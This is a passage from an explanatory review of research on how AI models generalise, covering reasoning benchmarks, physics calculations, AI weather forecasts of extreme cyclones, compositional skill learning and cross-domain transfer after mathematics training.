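Models released in 2026 do much better on tests of this type, but their accuracy still falls as the problems become more complex. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Petri nets, diagrams that engineers use to model systems such as factories and communication protocols. Places in the diagram hold tokens, and each permitted move removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. Models had to find, for example, the smallest number of moves that would put a given number of tokens in a given place, or decide whether the system could ever get stuck. The medium and hard versions of these questions used more complicated nets, with 1,600 questions at each level. Random guessing would score about 25%.

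| Model | Reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Medium | 84.3% | 70.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Default | 46.9% | 31.1% | 25.5% |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model writes before it answers. On the hard nets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored barely better than guessing at medium effort and 78% at extra high, with the same weights. Someone who tested it only at medium effort could easily have concluded that it couldn't solve such nets. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

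In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) found a steeper decline on a simpler task. Prolog is a programming language made up of facts and rules, where a rule might say that one statement is true if two others are. The researchers gave models a list of facts and rules and asked whether a particular statement followed from them. Each type of statement had only one rule, so a model could follow the chain back to the facts without choosing between rules. The depth of a problem is the number of rules in its longest chain.

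All eight models in the study were nearly perfect on the shallowest problems, but beyond a depth of 10 most scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was near that level at depth 22. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Several models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved, whether or not it could. Even their correct answers were often unreliable. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable, but the summaries of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

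Deeper problems are also longer. The median problem had 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) at depth 0 and about 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the effects of depth and length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave four models questions of different depths about the same lists of rules, each about 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy on these lists was 86% at depth 0 and 68% at depth 10. On short lists, it was 99% at depth 0. Length and depth therefore reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

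Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned a robust version of the method. That may be right, but the results also fit a model that has learned the method but overlooks facts in long texts. Such a model could mistake a provable statement for an unprovable one by missing a single fact, but it would have to invent a fact to make the opposite mistake. This would explain why the first mistake is so much more common. The researchers also limited most models to 64,000 tokens of output, and acknowledge that a higher limit might have raised the scores on the deeper problems.

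### When the model can use a computer

A model can write a program instead of carrying out thousands of repetitive steps in its own text, and an ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest of these problems in half a second. The fairest test of whether a model can adapt a known method to new values may therefore be one that gives it the tools a person would use.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested models on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. They asked specialists for problems whose answers nobody could look up or guess, and many adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers by changing its parameters. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. The models could search the web and write and run programs. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50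 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.

One problem concerns a black string, a relative of a black hole, in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. To adapt that solution, a physicist has to find the paper, derive the equations again for four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations break down. A physicist who co-wrote the paper took about a day to do this. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. Overall, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. The common view predicts this kind of mistake, copying a known solution without making the necessary changes, but by October 2026 the best models almost never made it on problems like these.

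Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, the mistakes turned out to be in the specialists' solutions. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. That problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, so the solver has to work backwards.

Without web search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 problems. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so the models must have memorised a large part of the physics literature. The test is therefore good evidence about new values in a field that the training data cover well, but little evidence about unfamiliar fields. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research. They ran each model only once. They also cannot rule out that some answers had leaked, because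 some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, but a few leaked answers would not explain a score of 49.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

It is hard to know what a language model's training data contained. Weather forecasting allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can remove particular events from the historical record, train a new network on the rest and test it on the events they removed. AI weather models learn to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and they produce longer forecasts by using each prediction as the next starting point.

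Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (a different Sun from the first author of OMEGA) applied this approach to tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers trained FourCastNet, a weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested the resulting networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that had reached Category 5, the highest category, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

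The networks trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. Their predicted pressures barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Removing the strong storms had also shrunk the training set by a quarter, so the researchers trained other networks on data that kept those storms but left out a random quarter of the snapshots. These networks did as well as the ones trained on everything, so the smaller training set did not cause the failure.

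The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and on the paths of the cyclones. An average score would not have shown that these networks miss the most dangerous storms.

The researchers also removed strong storms from one ocean basin at a time. Networks trained on strong cyclones from other basins, but none from the western Pacific, predicted that all the Pacific test storms would intensify. In 3 cases out of 13 they did about as well as networks trained on the full record. This transfer between oceans is an achievement because the input data indirectly reveal a storm's location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each region. A newer system, *Tianmu-TC* (2026), also works in five other ocean basins after training only on storms from the western North Pacific.

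Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although they also have very low pressures and the training data included plenty of them. They get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released as moist air rises and condenses, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. For these networks, a storm was familiar if the training data included storms of similar strength that worked in the same way, even if those storms were in a different ocean.

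The group later found the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024, the area around Dubai had about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the 33-millimetre maximum for that area in the models' training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data also included similar storms with as much rain or more in other parts of the northern hemisphere, so the models need not have extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai.

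To find out which data the forecast depended on, the researchers trained GraphCast further on an altered record. They capped the rainfall from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The resulting model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, so the original forecast must have relied on records of heavy rain elsewhere. The researchers call this "translocation", and they found no evidence of extrapolation from weaker events.

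However, models can underestimate extreme events for reasons other than a failure to generalise. For five storms that brought about 90 millimetres of rain or more, GraphCast predicted between 30 and 60, even though similar storms in its training data had reached 126. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, which smooths out small areas of very intense rain whether or not the network has seen such rain before.

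AI models now forecast cyclones well in practice because their developers train them on strong storms. The model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* learned partly from a worldwide database of past cyclones. Its forecasts for storms from 2023 to 2025 are as accurate as those other leading systems issued a day or more later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares AI models with a leading physics-based system on 178 cyclones. The two AI models in operational use had a larger relative advantage over that system near cyclones than across the globe. For record-breaking weather, conventional models that solve the equations of physics still do better, according to *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. We would expect this pattern if AI models can transfer what they learned from strong events but cannot extrapolate to stronger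 ones.

### Variation that nobody listed in advance

In all these experiments, researchers chose beforehand what would vary, such as the size of a matrix or the strength of a storm. Outside the laboratory, many things change at once and nobody has a list of them. Ecologists face this problem when they use image classifiers to identify animals. Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray of the University of Exeter argue that such models work reliably in the places where they were trained but rarely in new ones. In the university's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, O'Shea-Wheller says that a model trained on stock photographs of cats will do well on other stock photographs but won't be good at finding cats in the wild.

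The animals may be the same at a new site, while the background and much else in the picture differ. A network that learned to rely on the background, like the one that recognised camels by the sand, will make mistakes there, and Murray warns that it may be very confident about them. The two researchers argue from examples in wildlife and medical imaging, so their article does not establish how much performance usually drops. They recommend testing a model in the setting where people will use it. The cyclone results support this advice, because the usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the failure.

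## Can models combine skills they learned separately?

A problem with new values can be solved by the same method, but many problems require combining two or more known methods, and the number of combinations quickly outgrows the training data. Suppose a model has learned ten functions, each of which turns one string of characters into another. There are 100 ways to apply two of them in a row and 100 million ways to apply eight. With 24 functions, there are about 110 billion chains of eight. A developer can train the model on every function and every pair, but not on every long chain. If the model can solve only the combinations it was trained on, it will fail on almost all the long ones, however well it knows each function.

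### "Jump" and "jump twice"

In *Generalization without systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that recurrent networks, then the standard type for language, were bad at combining skills they had learned separately. They created SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands in simple English, each paired with the actions it stands for. "Walk twice", for instance, means WALK WALK. They trained networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they split the commands at random, the best networks got more than 99% right. In another test, the training set included "jump" only as a command on its own, but used the other verbs in all kinds of commands. On new commands such as "jump twice", the best network got only about 1% right.

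These networks had practised plenty of combinations, including "walk twice" and "look twice". They had just never seen "jump" in one.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks and changed the meanings of the words from one task to the next. Memorising meanings was useless, so the network had to learn to work them out from a few examples in each input and then combine the words. It got nearly all of SCAN's "jump" commands right, and on an invented language it did about as well as people. The network was an ordinary transformer, so the improvement came from the training. But it still failed completely on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in its training.

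### Mathematics and simulation code

More recent experiments with language models seem to contradict each other, even when the same group ran them. In one part of OMEGA, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two skills separately. They then tested it on problems designed to require combining the skills, not just using one after the other. The training often worked very well on the separate skills. On a problem about rotating polygons, for example, accuracy rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were about 6 points or less.

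Some of these failures may have occurred because the model had not learned one of the separate skills well. Training raised its accuracy at matching patterns of letters only from 6% to 22%. A model that gets most problems of one type wrong will also get most combinations involving that type wrong, even if it can combine skills.

The result was very different for DELTA's bouncing-object problems, where each of the six training families has one complication, such as a moving box or gravity. Sun and colleagues asked the trained model to write programs for problems that combined two, such as a moving box with gravity. The model had solved almost none of these problems before training, but afterwards it solved 60–70%, not much below its 70–85% on new problems with a single complication.

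Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how the parts fit together. In their account, programs combine structurally, because a programmer can put modules for gravity and a moving box into the same simulation, whereas mathematical skills combine strategically, because the solver has to invent new reasoning steps that use both skills.

This explanation fits at least one of the OMEGA problems. After training on common divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of single polynomials, the model did no better at finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In the earlier example of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, the only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and the real roots of the second are 2 and −2. A model that looked for a match between these roots would wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor, because the factor they share, x² + 1, has no real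 roots. Euclid's algorithm does find it. Dividing the first polynomial by the second leaves 4x³ − x² + 4x − 1, which equals (4x − 1)(x² + 1), and the next steps isolate x² + 1. But to use the algorithm here, the solver has to do more than join two modules, because it has to realise that a procedure for whole numbers also works for polynomials.

However, the two experiments also differ in other ways. The DELTA experiment used a newer model, 6,000 training problems instead of 1,000, and a mixture of six skills instead of two. Its training problems also had much more in common. Every program had to track positions, detect collisions and calculate bounces, so even the "single-skill" problems were in a sense practice at combining, because the model had to add one complication after another to basically the same simulator.

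A follow-up experiment in OMEGA also suggests that the important difference is not between code and mathematics, because models can combine some mathematical skills if the skills are closely matched. For the two most successful pairs, training on the separate skills improved accuracy on the combined problems by 7.5 and 15 points. The gain became much smaller when Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in a pair with a similar one, and it often disappeared or turned into a loss when they replaced both.

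### Two operations on a string

If a good structural fit were enough, models should easily combine skills when the output of one is the input to the next. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple case in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* They trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models learned two operations on five-character strings, called traversal and shift. Traversal replaces each character using a fixed table, in which T becomes 4, S becomes E, K becomes U, E becomes O and 3 becomes T. Shift moves the first character to the end.

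Every problem had two steps. In training, a model might be told to shift the string TSKE3 twice, moving the first character to the end each time. It would learn to write SKE3T and then KE3TS. Another problem might ask for two traversals of the same string, which replace each character with another, so the model would write 4EUOT and then replace each of those characters again. The test asked for one traversal and one shift. The correct steps for TSKE3 are 4EUOT and then EUOT4. Shifting first gives the same answer, with SKE3T as the intermediate step.

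The models got 0% of these problems right. Training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that reinforces a model's better-than-average attempts, made no difference. When mixed problems made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy rose to 75%, and reinforcement learning could then add up to 10 percentage points more. That 2.5% was still a lot of data, about 1.7 million examples of mixing two operations out of 67 million pretraining examples.

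It follows that a good structural fit is not enough by itself, at least for a small network that has seen nothing else. Ni and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why reinforcement learning could not help. They assume that it rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If Q is the base model's probability of answering a problem correctly, the best possible result under this trade-off is:

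new probability = aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

The number a is larger when the penalty is weaker. With a = 1,000, a model that starts with a 0.1% chance of success can reach 50%, but one that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance can reach only about one in a million. A model that starts at zero stays at zero.

This limit restricts large language models much less. Such a model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, and its pretraining text contains many examples of people combining skills. Its developers can also weaken the penalty, or start with easy combinations that the model sometimes gets right.

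### Practising the parts or the whole

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a language model. The model first learned a set of string functions one at a time. Reinforcement learning then gave it problems in which it had to apply one function to the output of another. The released training data include 500,000 problems with one function and 500,000 with two, and the tests use up to eight. After practising with two functions, the model could also solve longer chains. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills by combining old ones. However, the model learned to combine functions only during reinforcement learning, when it practised doing so.

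Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 of the same functions to compare training on single functions with training on chains of them. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to chains of three functions. They then gave one copy 300 steps of reinforcement learning on single functions and another copy 300 steps on chains of three. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 4.8% of test chains of four that neither copy had seen. Training on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and training on chains of three raised it to 42.6%.

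This comparison understates the importance of practice at combining, because even the copy trained on single functions had seen chains during fine-tuning.

In a related experiment, Kong and colleagues showed that a model's skills can be closely tied to the combinations it saw in training. After fine-tuning, a model solved 83% of problems when it had seen the same chain of three functions in training, but only 22% when the chain was new. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 98% and 55%. The gain was larger on new chains, where fine-tuning had left much more room for improvement.

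They also ran a test similar to the "jump" test. They removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement-learning data, then put them back either as single functions or inside chains. When the functions were put back only singly, the model still did poorly on longer chains that used them, but putting them back inside chains restored most of the lost performance. The model was of a much more capable type than those tested on SCAN eight years earlier, but it still could not readily combine a skill it had practised only on its own.

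*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with data structures, the arrangements that programs use to store information. A single-step problem might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step problem might ask it to make the same insertion, then delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

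He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single steps and another on sequences. On sequences that mixed insertions with deletions, the copy trained on single steps did little or no better than the original model. The copy trained on sequences became much better at sequences and was about as good as the other copy on single steps. The same asymmetry appeared in two other models and in a small test where a model had to call several software tools to answer one request.

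This is partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets 1% of single steps wrong, it could fail on up to 20% of sequences with 20 steps. The 20% limit holds only if the situations that arise during a sequence resemble those in the single-step training, and they may not when one kind of operation follows another. Generalising from whole sequences to single steps is easier, because a model that usually gets whole sequences right must usually get the first step right.

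Accumulated errors probably can't account for all of the failures. In the hardest problems, a model had to build a tree by working out several branches separately and later combining their results. The copy trained on single steps was almost perfect at those steps, yet its accuracy on whole trees quickly fell to nearly zero as they grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although it also got worse on larger ones. To combine the branches, a model has to find results it wrote down much earlier, and single-step problems give it no practice at this.

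He and colleagues left out models that developers had already trained heavily for reasoning. This makes it easier to see what the extra training did, but also makes the results less directly applicable to today's leading models.

### Does the practice have to come first?

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if its earlier training did not. Each problem consists of several calculations in a finite field (a number system with a fixed number of elements), with later calculations depending on earlier results. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five calculations worked well if the model had already seen two-calculation examples during fine-tuning. If it had seen only single calculations, the same training brought no improvement, even though the model had the necessary skills.

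This appears to conflict with Yuan and colleagues, whose model did learn to combine skills during reinforcement learning. One plausible reason for the difference is that their training included some problems with just two functions. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model knows every calculation but has only a 10% chance of passing each result correctly to the next one. It will solve a two-part problem, which requires one such step, on 10% of its attempts, but a five-part problem, which requires four, on only 0.01%. If it trained only on five-part problems, it would have almost no successes to learn from.

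*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports the view that models can combine skills they learned separately. It describes a transformer that was pretrained on simple chains of symbol replacements and then trained with a reward for correct final answers alone. After the reward training, it could solve problems that the pretrained model had rarely solved even with far more attempts. However, the pretraining had already included chains, so the model already had some experience of combining steps.

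### Joining ordinary mathematics problems

All these experiments use artificial tasks, so one could reasonably doubt that they apply to anything else. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead built training problems from pairs of ordinary mathematics questions. In one pair, the first question asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The solutions are 5 and 2, so the sum, X, is 7. The second asks for a simplified form of 2((5p + 1) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1÷3)(6p − 9). To join the two, the researchers replaced the 1 inside the first bracket with Y and added that Y is 6 less than X. A model must then solve the first question to find that Y = 1 before it can simplify the expression to 16p − 31.

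Xu and colleagues trained models of four sizes on such pairs and compared them with models trained on the original, separate questions. On problems made from three questions, the smallest model, which has 4 billion weights, scored 69% when trained on pairs and 40% when trained on separate questions. The largest, which has 30 billion, scored 78% and 58%.

The model benefited only when it had to use the answer to one question to solve the next. After training on separate questions, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 28.1% on six standard tests. It averaged 24.8% when trained on the same two questions placed side by side, and 30.3% when trained on properly joined questions with a training set of the same size. When the prompt included the intermediate answer, the score was 28.0%, so the model gained nothing from the joined format alone.

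The comparison models had trained on separate questions, but still solved between 40% and 70% of the three-part problems. In another comparison, reinforcement learning on ordinary questions raised a model's score by 2.3 points on those questions and by 6.6 points on joined ones. So training on individual skills can help a good deal with combinations when the model has already been trained on a lot of text. That text contains many multi-step solutions, so these models did not have to learn from scratch how to carry one result into the next step.

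### New combinations or just longer ones?

Many of these tests change both the combination of skills and its length. For example, a model trained on chains of three functions may be tested on unseen chains of four. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two changes with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target number using each of a few given numbers once. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

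The researchers grouped solutions by pattern, ignoring the particular numbers, so that 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They removed this pattern from the training set, along with every four-number pattern built from it, such as A/(B + C) + D. Division and addition still appeared in other patterns. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the remaining three- and four-number puzzles, learned to use the missing three-number pattern and then the longer patterns that contained it. Before this training, the model could already produce these patterns but very rarely used them for the right puzzles.

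This is good evidence that the model could make a new combination of operations when the problem was not also longer. It also counts against a simple division between structural and strategic tasks, because Countdown requires searching for a strategy that suits the numbers. But the model had trained on many other combinations of the same operations.

In a separate test on longer puzzles, models trained on three and four numbers solved about 70% of five-number puzzles and a little over 40% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. Some arrangements were much harder than others of the same length. For example, the way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is 8/(3 − 8/3), since the part in brackets equals one third. A model writing from left to right has to start dividing 8 by something before it writes the part in brackets. When the smallest model gave answers with this shape, with three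 numbers after the division sign, 61% were right, compared with 77% when the three numbers came before the sign and 88% when there were two on each side.

Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck and argue that it comes from the structure of the combination. It is less severe in larger models. For a model with 7 billion weights, the three figures were 80%, 83% and 91%.

A pattern can also look easier or harder than it is because of how often it appears in the training set. The usual method of generating Countdown puzzles can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways, but A/(B − C/D) in only one. Such puzzles would train a model far more on addition, and its average score would mostly reflect that. Park and colleagues avoided this by choosing the pattern first and then finding numbers to fit it.

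### How much practice is enough?

The studies broadly agree that a model needs some practice at combining skills before it can combine them freely. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, the models with no such practice failed completely. Where models succeeded, they had seen combinations during pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The DELTA experiment is the most obvious possible exception, but its model had seen a great deal of code beforehand, and each of its training programs already combined a complication with a simulator. The studies mainly disagree about whether reinforcement learning can provide the first practice, as Yuan and colleagues found, or can only build on earlier examples, as in *Select and Improve*.

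Models can learn to combine skills by practising only a small fraction of the possible combinations. With 24 functions, there are 13,824 possible chains of three, but eight chains can include every function once, though nobody has shown that training on so few would be enough. The "jump" test and the experiment with removed functions both suggest that each skill should appear in at least some combinations, and the Countdown result shows that training does not need to include every combination. The earlier experiment with waves is consistent with this, because training on one type of sum carried over to most of the others.

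When a model has to learn skills from its prompt, more examples of the separate skills can even make it worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) invented symbols for simple operations on words. An asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each operation alone and sometimes examples of both together.

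Across 12 models, adding examples that combined both operations improved accuracy, but adding examples of single operations usually reduced it. For Llama-13B, an early model from Meta, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each single operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often matched the problem to one kind of example and carried out only that operation. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote the single-operation examples to show which step of the full task each one covered. Most of the 12 models date from 2023, so newer ones may not have the same difficulty.

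A harness can do some of the combining by splitting a task into parts that the model can already handle. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) treats the harness itself as the part that generalises.

Robots still have great difficulty combining skills. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) tested systems that control robot arms, first on single skills and then on tasks that required several of them. The best-known system in the test, Pi0.5, scored 83.3% on single skills with one type of arm but completed only 15.8% of the combined tasks. With another type, the figures were 79.5% and 16.7%. Weak single skills explained only part of the gap, and the robots often completed some of the steps without finishing the task. Language models can train on millions of worked solutions in which people combine skills, but there is no comparable collection of recorded movements for robots.

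## Does training in one domain help in an unrelated one?

Developers train language models heavily on mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check the answers. Many hope that this training will also make the models better at other kinds of reasoning. If this cross-domain transfer occurs, a model will score higher in other domains after the training than before. An unchanged score means the model has only kept a skill it already had, and a lower score means it has forgotten some of that skill.

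Claims that a training method "generalises well" often don't show whether the training helped or harmed performance in another domain, because they compare two methods with each other instead of with the model before training. Suppose a model solves 40% of planning problems before any training in mathematics. After training, it solves 35% with one method and 20% with another. The first method is better, but both made the model worse at planning.

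### Mathematics training and general ability

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights and no training to follow instructions. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another copy by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to problems from the same set. They then gave both copies twelve tests, four in each of three groups.

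| Average score | Before | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks (conversation, instructions, false statements, common sense about time) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the RL copy's average on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

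Huan and colleagues conclude that RL on mathematics generalises well, while fine-tuning often makes a model lose general abilities. They saw a similar difference among more than 20 published models.

However, about two-thirds of the RL copy's gain on other reasoning comes from a single planning test, ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same base model scored 54.3% on this test without any extra training. The 10.7% therefore probably reflects how the first group posed the questions or read the answers more than the model's planning ability. A model with no training in following instructions may be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the required form, and training on any problems with checked answers could fix that. Without ACPBench, RL still raised the average on other reasoning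 from 36.6% to 46.2%, a good result, while fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5%.

The RL copy's gains on the non-reasoning tasks are less certain. In the first study, its score for following instructions rose from 69.2% to 70.0%, and its score for spotting false statements rose from 35.7% to 40.7%. The second study used the same base model and the same collection of mathematics problems, but the score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, and the score for spotting false statements fell from 35.8% to 29.1%. Small differences in training or testing must be enough to reverse the result.

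The finding that fine-tuning does more damage held up better, and the models' writing gives some idea of why. Huan and colleagues asked both trained copies to write a resignation email, then checked how likely the original model was to produce each token. The original model ranked 14 of the RL copy's tokens differently, compared with 158 of the fine-tuned copy's. Those 158 included "Hmm" and many instances of "Wait", so the style of a long mathematical solution had carried over to a short email.

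*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this family of models on separate skills such as calculating, listing cases and recalling facts. Fine-tuning tended to strengthen one or two skills and push others below their starting level, while RL kept the skills more balanced. Neither method helped much on tasks that need little reasoning.

### Which domains gain from others?

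In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared RL training in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation and tables. (Ziheng Cheng is the first author of the paper that retested the base model.) In the simulation problems, the model must work out what a piece of code will output, or what input it received, without running it. For each domain, the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy in all six domains. They repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-weight model.

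Training in other domains improved the model's performance on mathematics, programming and science problems. Its performance on logic, simulation and table problems improved little unless the training included problems of the same kind. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues think this is because the pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so the model already has the relevant abilities and RL on almost anything can bring them out. They think it has to learn the rarer skills from scratch.

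That would be a refined version of the common view, in which transfer reaches only the domains that pretraining covered. But the researchers inferred the coverage rather than measured it, and their results allow another explanation. Even within mathematics and programming, easy tests gained much more from training in other domains than hard ones did. The tests with the lowest starting scores, which included some in the rarer domains, gained almost nothing. Training in other domains may help with easy problems but not with hard ones, however familiar the tested domain is.

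The clearest failure to transfer was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. Models that other groups had trained with RL on mathematics alone scored about 1% or less, even with 32 billion weights. The researchers' own models, whose training covered all six domains and included zebra puzzles, scored 39% and 45%. The test gives partial credit, so even random guesses should earn some points. The mathematics models scored so close to zero that they seem to have often failed to give a complete answer in the required form, and they may be better at the logic than their scores suggest.

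Training in one domain can also harm performance in another, and developers who track only the first domain would easily miss it. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared RL on all their mathematics problems with RL on a harder selection. The model trained on the harder problems scored higher on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition (21.7% against 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises (73.1% against 82.3%). Its HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 training steps.

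The researchers tried the simplest remedy, which was to train one model on all 18,000 problems together. In each domain, this model did about as well as the specialist, and sometimes better. Learning one skill did not require losing another, at least with six domains.

### The same problems with opposite effects

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues tested whether the same mathematics problems help or harm different models in the same way, as they should if the benefit depends only on the two domains. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same RL training on 48,000 problems from the collection that Huan's group had used. These are some of the results.

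| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
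| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 78.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, although a few of the changes were under one percentage point. Both models also became slightly less accurate at deciding which requests to refuse.

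Gemma-3-12B-IT and Qwen3-14B-Base come from different makers, and only Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. Gemma started higher on most of the tests and gained much less in mathematics, at most 4.4 points on any test. Some of Qwen's improvement outside mathematics may therefore come from learning to follow instructions, which Gemma had already learned to do. The comparison is good evidence that a training set's effect on other domains depends on the model, but it can't show which difference between the models is responsible.

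One of Qwen's failures shows that a model can score lower on a test while keeping the skill being tested. A prompt asked for five facts about the physical characteristics of axolotls, and the right response was a single call to a software tool. The original model made the call and stopped. After the mathematics training, the model made the same correct call, but then wrote an imaginary continuation of the exchange and repeated the call several times, so its response counted as wrong.

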